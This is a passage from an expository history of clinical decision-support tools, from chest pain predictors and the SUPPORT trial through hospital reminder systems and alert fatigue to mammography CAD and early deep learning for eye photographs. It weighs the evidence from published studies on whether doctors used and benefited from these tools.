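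A second tool, the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument, used seven facts from the patient's history and ECG to estimate the probability of a heart attack or unstable angina (new or worsening chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). It reduced unnecessary coronary care admissions by 30% in a 1984 trial in which a research assistant calculated the probability for the doctor. *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987) reports a test of the tool at a community hospital in Pittsburgh, where doctors read the probability from a table in 30 to 60 seconds.

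In the first phase, a randomised trial, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients. The investigators then dropped the consent forms and left the worksheets in a dispenser for doctors to use as they wished. Doctors used them for 2 of the next 71 patients. Of the six doctors who had used the instrument most, only one thought the time it took was a problem. All six said they learned nothing new from it, and none wanted to keep it.

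Those doctors had reasonable grounds for not relying on the instrument. Its probabilities matched what happened to patients fairly well, but it was only moderately good at telling which patients were ill. It could also give the same probability to a patient whose ECG showed an obvious heart attack and to one with an old, harmless abnormality. Corey and Merenstein report that doctors who had seen such an error stopped believing the instrument in later cases. They also calculated that the 30% reduction in the earlier trial meant a changed decision for only one in 16 patients with chest pain. A doctor judging the instrument from memory would therefore have recalled few cases in which it had helped.

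Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reproduced this loss of trust in experiments published in 2015. People who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it forecast better than a person. But the Pittsburgh doctors had another reason not to rely on the instrument, because it rarely gave them useful information.

### Learning the rule without consulting it

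Lee Green and David Mehr ran a similar trial at a 100-bed rural hospital, where trainee doctors in family practice chose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In alternate weeks for a year, the trainees had pocket cards with the instrument's probabilities. The cards made no difference to their decisions. Green and Mehr found in earlier records that use of the coronary care unit had dropped sharply before the trial, after Green explained the instrument at a departmental conference. The trainees had become as accurate as the instrument at its best, whether or not they consulted it.

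Green and Mehr suggest that the talk drew attention to the few facts that mattered. In an accompanying editorial, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) gives some of the credit to informal feedback in the following months. The before-and-after comparison comes from one small hospital, so something else may have contributed. Still, de Dombal's group had found much the same with its teaching package for abdominal pain.

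It also complicates the trial by Lee and colleagues. A doctor who learns from a rule during the weeks with stickers still remembers it two weeks after the stickers stop. Any such learning would have improved care both with and without stickers, hiding some of the benefit.

### SUPPORT and forecasts for the seriously ill

The most ambitious attempt to change care with forecasts was SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments. It enrolled adults with one or more of nine life-threatening diagnoses at five American teaching hospitals, and 47% of them died within six months. The investigators wanted fewer patients to spend their last days in pain and on machines, and thought better information and more conversation would achieve this.

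*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes the formula behind the forecasts. The formula estimates a patient's chance of surviving for up to 180 days from their diagnosis, age, time already spent in hospital, any cancer, neurological function and 11 bodily measurements taken on the third day of the study. It was tested on a new group of patients by comparing pairs in which one patient survived and the other died. The formula gave the survivor the higher chance in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors did equally well, although the formula's percentages were slightly closer to the actual death rates. Combining the formula's estimates with the doctors' raised the score to 82%.

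*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results. For two years the researchers only observed patients, 4,301 in all. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients did not want resuscitation. Nearly half of the orders not to resuscitate were written within two days of death. According to their families, half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had moderate or severe pain at least half the time.

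In the second phase, the investigators randomly assigned doctors, by specialty group, to an intervention or control group. Doctors of the 2,652 patients in the intervention group received the survival forecasts and estimates of future disability and the likely result of resuscitation. A specially trained nurse also talked repeatedly with the patient, family and staff about prognosis, pain and the patient's wishes. The 2,152 patients in the control group received usual care.

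The intervention improved none of the outcomes. With it, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors, compared with 37% without it. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Ratio, intervention to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence or timing of orders not to resuscitate | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctor knew that the patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
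| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

Doctors may have become slightly better informed about their patients' wishes, but treatment did not change as a result. Reported pain was the same or slightly higher.

Lee and colleagues had blamed their own failure on the lack of human contact. SUPPORT casts doubt on that explanation, because its nurses provided a great deal of contact and it failed too. In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) collected the explanations that others had offered, including that the intervention was too polite, that doctors found the nurses too easy to ignore, and that it started too late in each patient's illness. They examined ten explanations and judged each inadequate. They left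 an eleventh for a companion paper: that it was a mistake to try to improve the care of dying patients one decision at a time. Several of them had worked on SUPPORT, so they had an interest in defending how it was carried out, but the eleventh explanation, which they did not reject, is unflattering to SUPPORT.

SUPPORT is poor evidence that doctors reject superior advice. Its formula ranked patients no better than doctors did, so most of its forecasts were probably close to what the doctors already believed.

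### The reputational cost of using an aid

Doctors might also avoid an aid because of how it makes them look. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) used written scenarios in four experiments to test how an aid affects people's opinion of a doctor. Students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture in the first experiment and a possible blood clot in the leg in the second. The doctor used no aid, an unspecified computer aid, or one from a prestigious medical centre. The third experiment repeated the comparison with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room. In the fourth, 131 medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or overrode one by treating the patient more or less aggressively than it advised.

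In all four experiments, participants gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no aid. Doctors who used an aid were rated lower even when it had a prestigious developer, and future doctors rated them lower too. Doctors therefore have some reason to worry that using an aid will make them look less competent. But Arkes and colleagues measured opinions of imaginary doctors, and did not show that real doctors avoid aids for this reason. This worry is also unlikely to explain the result of the chest pain trial, in which patients had little reason to notice a sticker or a flowsheet.

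### The case for the doctors

When a patient has chest pain, missing a heart attack is a much worse error than admitting the patient needlessly, which costs money and means a night or two in hospital. *Impact of a chest-pain guideline on clinical decision-making*, an Australian paper, cites estimates that up to 5% of patients sent home from emergency departments have an unrecognised heart attack, and that their mortality is four times that of admitted patients.

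Suppose a doctor considers one missed heart attack as bad as 50 needless admissions. Admitting the patient is then the better choice whenever

probability of a heart attack × 50 > probability of no heart attack × 1

which is true at any probability above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the doctor's own estimate is 15% and an accurate rule gives 5%, the rule has corrected a large error and the patient should still be admitted. In Coiera's strict sense, the correction has no value. The lowest probability on the Pittsburgh worksheet was 4%, so this doctor could never have sent a patient home on its advice.

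*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. Where rules and doctors differ, it is probably because they use different thresholds between "ill" and "well", and which threshold is better depends on the harm done by each kind of error. A doctor with lower specificity than a rule may be more afraid of missing an illness, and that fear is sometimes justified.

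The argument is weaker when the choice is between two hospital beds, because staff can still move a patient who gets worse. The trainees in the rural hospital faced that choice, and they did change their decisions.

Rules also ignore facts outside their inputs. Meehl's example was a formula that correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema on most Friday nights. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. In medicine such exceptions can be common. In *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule*, Reilly and Durairaj tested a later rule by Goldman's group on patients at Cook County Hospital in Chicago. Of the patients in the rule's lowest risk group, 27% had other illnesses that needed hospital treatment. The rule could be right about their hearts and still be a bad guide to whether they should be admitted, so a doctor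 who relied on it to send them home would have shown automation bias.

Finally, in the doctors' favour, a prediction alone does not determine what to do. A 20% chance of surviving six months may lead one patient to refuse a ventilator and another to ask for every possible treatment. *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006) separates prediction rules, which estimate a probability, from decision rules, which recommend an action, and notes that researchers have tested very few of either for their effect on care.

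### The Ottawa ankle rules

Doctors did follow some rules, including the Ottawa ankle rules. In the early 1990s, nearly every patient who came to a Canadian emergency department with an injured ankle had an X-ray, though few had a fracture. Under the rules, a patient does not need an ankle X-ray if they can take a few steps and feel no tenderness when the doctor presses on specific parts of the ankle bones.

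In the first trial, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), ankle X-rays fell by 28% at a university hospital that adopted the rules and rose by 2% at a comparison hospital. The rules identified all 74 ankle fractures. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) then tested the rules at eight hospitals, which introduced them with a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters. Among 12,777 patients, the share who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% in the year before to 60.9% in the year after, and it fell at every hospital. Patients without a fracture who skipped the X-ray left about half an hour sooner. Among patients followed up by telephone, doctors had missed a fracture in 0.5% of those without an X-ray and 0.4% of those with one, and all of these fractures healed.

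Stiell and colleagues credit the ankle rules' high sensitivity and the simple choice they offer between X-ray and no X-ray, which busy doctors may find easier to use than a probability. A simple choice cannot be enough by itself, since Lee and colleagues had also given doctors a recommendation. The ankle rules had two other advantages over the chest pain tools. They changed about one decision in five, compared with one in 16 for the chest pain tools, so doctors could see that they were useful. Mistakes also did little harm, because a patient whose ankle still hurt after a week could come back.

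Patients did not seem to mind going without an X-ray either. At the first hospital, 95% of those sent home without one were satisfied with their care, compared with 96% of those who had one. The penalty that Arkes and colleagues found for doctors who use a computer may not apply to a doctor who follows a rule while carefully examining the ankle.

Even so, persuading doctors that the rules were good was not enough to spread them. At ten other hospitals, doctors praised the rules and the teaching sessions about them, but X-ray use rose from 73% to 78%. At five hospitals that had no sessions, it fell from 75% to 65%. One difference is that Stiell's group asked doctors to complete a form for each patient, which they did for 77% of patients. The form may have accounted for some of the effect, as it did at Leeds.

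### Cook County

Brendan Reilly and colleagues had more success with chest pain, as they reported in *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002). They adapted the later Goldman rule, which predicts life-threatening complications, rather than heart attacks, within 72 hours. It sorts patients into four risk groups using the ECG and three other findings. After three months of training and pilot testing, Cook County's emergency department made the rule standard practice.

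The investigators compared 207 patients from 1997 with 1,008 from 1999. In 1999, doctors sent 36% of patients without a major complication to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward instead of a cardiac bed, up from 21% in 1997. Of the patients with a major complication, 94% were in a cardiac bed, compared with 89% in 1997. Such complications were too rare for the study to rule out a change in safety in either direction. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2019) praises the design but points out that the rule is of little use to a hospital without the right beds free.

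The rule was far from perfect, since major complications occurred in 6% of its "low" risk patients but only 4% of its "moderate" risk patients. It was reliable for "very low" risk patients, of whom 0.8% had a complication, and all of the improvement came from different decisions about that group.

The contrast between the two hospitals' results is only suggestive, because the hospitals differed in many ways and Lee and colleagues had the stronger study design. Both groups told doctors where to send the patient. But at Cook County the advice was department policy, and doctors had practised using it beforehand. A doctor who followed it did not have to defend the choice alone. Cook County also sent very low-risk patients to an observation unit or a ward, so if the rule was wrong about a patient, that patient was still in the hospital.

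## Reminders, alerts and test interpretation inside hospital systems, 1976 to 2020

By the early 1990s, articles about diagnostic programs often began with the disclaimer that years of research had produced none in widespread use. Randolph Miller, who helped build INTERNIST-1 and QMR, agreed in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994) that no single diagnostic system was widely used, but he called the disclaimer misleading because diagnostic systems, most of them simple, were by then ubiquitous.

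If Miller was right, whether medical expert systems failed depends partly on which programs people count. The programs that hospitals adopted mostly did narrower tasks than diagnosis. They interpreted a single test, reminded a doctor about an overdue task or checked a drug order. Most also got their data from an instrument or an existing record, so the doctor had little or nothing to type.

### Heart tracings and lung tests

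A computer can read an ECG directly because it is an electrical signal. An interpretation program measures the height, width and timing of each wave, compares them with stored criteria, and prints a suggested reading on the tracing for a doctor to confirm or correct. By the late 1980s manufacturers were building these programs into ordinary ECG machines.

Hospitals adopted ECG programs for reasons other than superior accuracy. In *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (1991), Jos Willems and colleagues tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on ECGs from 1,220 people whose diagnoses were known from other evidence. The typical program classified 69.7% correctly and the typical cardiologist 76.3%. But the program's reading arrived within seconds, required no effort from the doctor, and was available at night, when a cardiologist might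 not be.

Errors in the computer's ECG interpretations could also mislead doctors. In a 2003 experiment by Tsai and colleagues, 30 trainee doctors read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, they gave the same wrong reading 68% of the time if they could see its interpretation and 35% of the time if they could not. Despite this automation bias, the program made the trainees more accurate overall.

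PUFF, which interpreted lung-function tests, is a closer comparison with MYCIN because it used the same reasoning method. Researchers at Stanford and at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco built it in the late 1970s by adding rules about the lungs to EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN with the medical knowledge removed. A patient breathed into an instrument that measured how much air the lungs held and how fast the patient could blow it out. PUFF turned the measurements into a draft report on the type and severity of any disease. Its builders reported in 1983 that the hospital's lung specialist accepted about 85% of the drafts unchanged.

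Backward chaining through rules therefore did not prevent routine use. The specialist already had to write a report on every test, and PUFF removed most of that work, whereas MYCIN would have given the doctor more work.

### McDonald's reminders

Clement McDonald, a doctor in Indianapolis, thought that many medical errors were oversights. A doctor may know that a drug calls for regular blood tests and still forget to order one when busy. McDonald's program searched a clinic's computerised records before each visit and printed reminders for the doctor. It had 390 rules, mostly about using drugs, recognising their side effects and ordering laboratory tests.

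In a trial published in 1976, nine doctors took the appropriate action 51% of the time with a computer reminder and 22% of the time without one. The program needed no more medical knowledge than the doctors had, and it reached doctors who did not realise they needed help.

By 1984 McDonald's group had more than 1,000 rules, and a larger trial again improved preventive care but did not clearly improve patients' health. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reports that the trial's main analysis found no improvement in weight, blood pressure, hospital admissions or emergency visits. A later analysis of patients who were due a flu or pneumonia vaccine found fewer winter admissions and emergency visits. This effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the investigators chose the subgroup after the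 trial.

### The HELP system at LDS Hospital

The most ambitious hospital system of this kind was HELP, which the cardiologist Homer Warner built with his colleagues Reed Gardner and Allan Pryor at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. *The HELP Hospital Information System* (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999) traces the idea to an incident in the unit for patients recovering from heart surgery. A computer there lit a yellow lamp when a patient's measurements showed an abnormal trend. Warner once found the lamp on and a nurse checking the patient's blood pressure with an arm cuff, although a tube in the patient's other arm was already measuring it. The lamp had alerted her but given her nothing she could interpret. The surgeons reviewed the data, realised that blood was collecting around the patient's heart, and operated again at once. Warner wanted a program that would recognise the pattern next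 time.

HELP stored its medical knowledge alongside the hospital's records and checked each new piece of data as it arrived, so nobody had to suspect a problem or start a consultation. For example, if the laboratory reported a dangerously high potassium level, the program paged that patient's nurse.

Doctors entered little of the data. The laboratory and the intensive-care monitors sent their results automatically, and nurses typed most of the rest at terminals beside the beds. On a typical day in the late 1990s, staff logged on more than 12,000 times. Nurses accounted for 47% of these sessions and doctors for 11%, and nearly 60% of sessions lasted three minutes or less. In a survey answered by 246 doctors and 374 nurses in the early 1990s, neither group felt the program's advice reduced their power to decide. Older staff and those with less computer experience were no more hostile than the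 rest.

HELP's reminders about antibiotics before surgery show how much the placement of a reminder can matter. Patients having certain operations should get an antibiotic shortly beforehand to prevent wound infection. When HELP began reminding doctors of this, the share of suitable patients who got one rose from 40% to 58%, and wound infections fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. The hospital then printed the same reminder on the operating schedule, and by 1994 the share had reached 99.1%. These are before-and-after figures from the system's builders, and other changes over the same years may have contributed.

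### The LDS antibiotic adviser

HELP's antibiotic adviser, which was similar to MYCIN, recommended drugs, doses and length of treatment for patients with known or suspected infections. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection Using Computer Decision-Support* reports a 1994 test of an earlier version. Doctors who had it were more likely to order a suitable drug within 12 hours of sending a sample to the laboratory, and 88% said they would recommend it to other doctors.

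The full version appeared in Evans (1998), *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents*. Scott Evans and colleagues tested it for a year in a 12-bed intensive care unit. According to Relias Media's commentary on the study, *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Anti-Infective*, the program drew on the patient's record, X-ray reports, laboratory results and allergies, and on continually updated data on which drugs still worked against the bacteria found in that hospital. It also adjusted doses for patients whose kidneys or liver were working poorly. Doctors saw the recommendation as they ordered the drugs on the computer, and they were free to ignore it.

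The investigators compared all 545 patients admitted that year with the 1,136 admitted in the two years before. The groups differ in size, so the table gives their counts as rates.

| Events per 100 patients admitted | Two years before | Year with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for a drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Excessive doses | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Drugs that did not work against the patient's bacteria | 18.1 | 2.2 |
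| Injuries caused by the drugs | 2.5 | 0.7 |

These improvements are large, and the last row shows a benefit to patients. However, that benefit rests on only four injuries in the year with the adviser and 28 in the two years before. The death rate was 22% in both periods. Infection is usually only one of several serious problems in intensive care, so better antibiotics may save few lives there. A study of this size would have missed a small effect.

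The most quoted results, on cost and length of stay, are much weaker. Evans compared patients who always received the recommended treatment with those who did not.

| Patients treated for infection | Number | Average stay | Average hospital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adviser | 766 | 12.9 days | $35,283 |
| With it, advice always followed | 203 | 10.0 days | $26,315 |
| With it, advice not always followed | 195 | 16.7 days | $44,865 |

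It looks as if following the advice saved three days and $9,000. But doctors chose when to follow it, and they probably departed from it more often for the sickest and most complicated patients. A long stay also gives a doctor more occasions to depart from the advice, so patients who stayed longer were more likely to end up in the last row whatever the quality of the advice. Combining the two groups removes this problem:

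average stay with the adviser = (203 × 10.0 + 195 × 16.7) / 398 = 13.3 days

The same calculation gives an average cost of about $35,400. On average, patients therefore stayed about as long and cost about as much as before, although spending on the anti-infective drugs fell from $340 to about $261 per treated patient. Gardner and colleagues nevertheless list shorter stays and lower hospital costs among the adviser's effects.

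Even with these limits, the study is the best counterexample to the view that doctors will not take a computer's advice on antibiotics. Doctors followed the LDS program's advice throughout treatment for half of their patients. The program avoided the practical obstacles that had worried MYCIN's builders, because doctors did not have to answer a long series of questions and it ran on a system that staff already used all day.

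Other hospitals found this hard to copy. By 1998 nine hospitals in LDS Hospital's parent group had HELP, but only three had its infectious disease functions. Gardner and colleagues blame the large initial cost, the slow return and each hospital's belief that it was unique. The first hospital after LDS to install HELP put a manager with an accounting background in charge, and within a year its system had begun to look like a billing system. The group later gave the job mainly to doctors trained in medical computing. Some of the antibiotic adviser's developers produced a commercial version, TheraDoc.

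### Average effects across trials

LDS Hospital was unusual, so its results do not show what a typical hospital could expect. Garg and colleagues reviewed 100 controlled trials of decision support published up to 2004. They counted a trial as a success if at least half of its measured outcomes showed a statistically significant improvement.

| Type of system | Trials in which doctors' performance improved |
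|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 of 10 |
| Reminders for preventive care | 16 of 21 |
| Managing a known disease | 23 of 37 |
| Choosing or dosing drugs | 19 of 29 |

Diagnostic systems did worst, although ten trials are too few for a firm ranking. The successes included the 1984 trial of the heart disease instrument that Corey and Merenstein later tested in Pittsburgh, and the failures included the Whipps Cross trial of the Leeds program. Miller's objection therefore holds for decision support in general, but it is a weak defense of programs that tried to diagnose patients.

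Only 7 of the 52 trials that measured patients' health found an improvement, and none found fewer deaths. Most were too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, so these results are only weak evidence that the systems failed to help patients. More worryingly, trials run by a system's developers succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 28% for trials run by outsiders. Developers may have judged their own work generously or published mainly their successes. They may also have been better at getting colleagues to use the system, in which case the benefit was real but would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

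Systems that prompted the doctor automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for those the doctor had to start. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, looked for such features in 70 randomised trials. Four were linked with success:

- the advice appeared automatically as part of the clinician's workflow
- it recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient
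- it came at the time and place of the decision
- a computer generated it, instead of staff searching the charts by hand.

Of 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved care. MYCIN and QMR lacked the first, because doctors had to consult them deliberately. Involving local clinicians in development made little difference, and neither did providing references to support the advice, which is some evidence against the Stanford group's belief that doctors rejected programs mainly for want of explanations. However, Kawamoto and colleagues found the four features by searching the same trials in which they then counted successes, which tends to overstate the features' effect. The features may also be more common in systems that do easier tasks, since prompting a doctor about a vaccination is simpler than prompting one about a puzzling fever.

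The average gain in the trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed was only 5.8 percentage points, which a count of successes does not show. Gains were 4.8 points larger when clinicians had to record a reason for rejecting the advice, and 4.4 points larger when they could carry out the recommendation from the same screen. Kwan and colleagues found no sign that hospitals with mature home-grown systems, such as LDS, did better than others.

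### How warnings teach doctors to ignore them

A prompt that appears automatically interrupts the doctor whether or not it is useful. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Saul Weingart and colleagues (2003) found that doctors in five American primary care practices overrode 91% of allergy alerts and 89% of alerts about serious drug interactions.

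A doctor may have good reason to override an alert, for example if the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. Doctors who reviewed the alerts for Weingart's team judged more than a third of them inappropriate, and the team found few injuries among patients whose doctors had overridden an alert. The team concluded that the system issued warnings too readily.

The danger is that doctors stop reading the warnings at all. Suppose a doctor sees 100 drug warnings a month, of which 5 concern a real danger, and that one in ten of the dangers the doctor ignores leads to harm that the doctor hears about. The chance that dismissing a warning unread has a visible bad result is

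0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The other 199 dismissals save a little time and seem to do no harm. At this rate the doctor is reminded of the risk once every two months, and by then dismissing warnings has become a habit.

Removing warnings can therefore make patients safer. Suppose 5 of the 100 warnings a doctor receives each month matter, and the doctor has come to read only one warning in ten. He or she will notice an average of 0.5 real dangers a month. Now suppose the hospital switches off 80 warnings, including one that matters. If the doctor reads half of the remaining 20, he or she will notice an average of 2 real dangers a month, four times as many as before, even though the system now misses more. The shorter list does better as long as the doctor reads more than one in eight of its warnings.

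Few researchers have tested this kind of change. Only 19 of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues included mentioned alert fatigue in their design. Trials that took it into account did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Use of computer decision support in an antimicrobial stewardship program (ASP)* (Evans, Olson and colleagues, 2015) describes another remedy, tried by LDS Hospital's parent group. The group's newer tools send antibiotic alerts to pharmacists and infection specialists whose job is to review them, so bedside doctors hear only about the cases the reviewers think worth raising. The reviewers said the tools helped them decide which patients to look at first.

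### Two recent antibiotic systems

Doctors may not use advice even when it is built into the record. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (Bosetti, Grant and Catho, 2025) describes COMPASS, a Swiss trial of an antibiotic adviser within the hospital's ordering system. The adviser did not reduce antibiotic use, and doctors used it in only one in four admissions in which they prescribed antibiotics. They complained that it took extra time, but when the investigators timed doctors on written cases, ordering through the adviser generally took no longer than ordering without it. The doctors may have misjudged the time, or the written cases may leave out the interruptions that make an unfamiliar screen slow on a busy ward.

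Bosetti and colleagues also report that 82% of 825 studies of programs to improve antibiotic use had a before-and-after design, like the LDS study. In another review they cite, computer systems appeared to make appropriate prescribing about 1.5 times as likely, but the results of the high-quality studies alone were consistent with no effect.

Kwan and colleagues doubted in 2020 that a pop-up could discourage doctors from using broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria but encourage resistance. They argued that a doctor with a very sick patient worries about that patient getting worse, not about the harm resistance does to the public. Two large randomised trials later found that prompts could reduce the use of these drugs. The American Hospital Association's *Hospital studies identify better way to prescribe best antibiotic for patient* (2024) describes the trials, which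 covered 220,000 patients at 59 American hospitals. When a doctor treated pneumonia or a urinary infection in a patient with a low risk of resistant bacteria, the computer recommended a standard antibiotic. Use of the broader drugs was 28% lower for pneumonia and 17% lower for urinary infections than in hospitals without the prompts.

The prompt gave doctors a reason to think that the narrower drug was safe for the individual patient, which directly addressed the worry that Kwan and colleagues described. The lead researcher, Shruti Gohil, told Medscape, as quoted by UCI Health (2024), that doctors had needed "something to hang their hat on". The hospitals also gave doctors education and feedback on their prescribing, so the trials cannot isolate the effect of the prompt, though Gohil thought the prompt mattered most.

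## Computers that read mammograms and eye photographs, 1998 to 2026

The reminders and prompts that changed care mostly appeared automatically, needed no typing and reached the clinician at the moment of decision. Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms had all these advantages, and insurers also paid for it. American radiologists came to use it on most screening mammograms, but the largest studies of ordinary practice suggest it did not help them find more cancers.

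A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists who screen women without symptoms find cancer in about 5 of every 1,000, and they recall many more for further tests of suspicious findings. The computer-aided detection (CAD) programs of the 1990s searched the image for patterns typical of cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium specks or dense masses with spiky edges, and marked each one. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then display the marks and decide whether any deserved another look.

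### How payment spread computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms in 1998. The evidence came largely from selected sets of mammograms, on which the programs had marked a high proportion of the cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists were still using CAD on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, according to the paper, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and the country was spending more than $400 million a year on it.

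The timing suggests that payment was the main cause, since CAD had been on sale for about four years with little uptake before payment began. The switch from film to digital mammograms in the same years probably helped too, because a digital image could go straight to the program, whereas staff had to scan a film first. Payment might also have had less effect if using CAD had taken radiologists as much effort as using MYCIN would have taken doctors.

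### More recalls without more cancers

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports that the study covered more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities adopted CAD, their radiologists recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found rose by only 0.05 per 1,000 mammograms.

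Lehman and colleagues later studied digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, comparing 495,818 that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The table shows their results beside those from Fenton's seven facilities.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
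| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Fenton's study could have missed a real benefit. Only 156 women at the seven facilities had cancer after CAD arrived, so the rise in sensitivity might have been real. The radiologists were also new to the program. Fenton's team then analysed 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at the facilities that adopted CAD fell by only half a percentage point, and sensitivity did not change. Inexperience may therefore explain some of the early false alarms, but CAD showed no benefit once radiologists had more experience with it. Lehman and colleagues checked for the effect of inexperience by leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and their results did not change.

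Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. The radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This comparison is more worrying because it removes differences between radiologists, but the researchers advise caution because it was a subgroup analysis and the radiologists had read most of their mammograms with CAD.

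Other researchers defended CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by the radiologist Matthew Gromet's group, in which CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two. Two readers generally find more cancers than one, so this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the American results. Radiologists in a trial may have considered the marks more carefully than radiologists in routine practice. The American studies were also not randomised, so facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

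### Why the marks did so little

A calculation by Lehman and colleagues explains much of the problem. On the most optimistic view, CAD improves sensitivity by a fifth, which means finding about one more cancer per 1,000 women. The program would also put between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms, and the radiologist would have to dismiss them all while still acting on the one useful mark.

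Suppose a radiologist dismisses 99% of 3,000 false marks. If the remaining 30 are on different women, the radiologist recalls 30 healthy women to find at most one more cancer. This is close to the increase of 31 recalls per 1,000 at Fenton's facilities. A radiologist can avoid the extra recalls by dismissing nearly every mark, but is then likely to dismiss the useful one too. The same difficulty leads to alert fatigue with drug warnings.

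The test sets hid the difficulty because they contained so many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been reported as clear. Doctors had found cancer in 31 of the women within the next two years. The radiologists identified 32% of these cancers without CAD and 42% with it, but with CAD they also recalled more healthy women. About a quarter of the mammograms came from women who had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. A radiologist who knows that cancers are common in a test has much better reason to take a CAD mark seriously.

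Lehman and colleagues cite a study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it. This automation bias could explain a fall in sensitivity. However, Lehman and colleagues also cite another large study, which found that the marks did not influence radiologists in either direction.

CAD did help radiologists find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and often shows up as calcium specks. In Lehman's data, they found 1.2 cases per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without. The benefit to patients is uncertain because some of these cancers would never have caused harm. CAD did not make it easier to find invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into the surrounding tissue. In a commentary on Lehman's study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD, as The Hospitalist reported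 in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

### Deep learning and photographs of the eye

By then researchers had begun to use deep learning, in which a network with many layers learns from labelled examples which patterns matter, so programmers don't have to describe them. One of its first medical successes was in diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent this if they find the damage early. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye examinations, but many do not get them.

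In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on about 128,000 photographs of the back of the eye, which 54 eye specialists had graded. They tested it on two new sets of photographs. At its more sensitive setting, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity was 93.4% on the larger set, and the results on the other set were almost the same. Michael Abràmoff, an eye doctor and computer scientist at the University of Iowa, and colleagues published similar results that year for a program that later became the commercial system IDx-DR.

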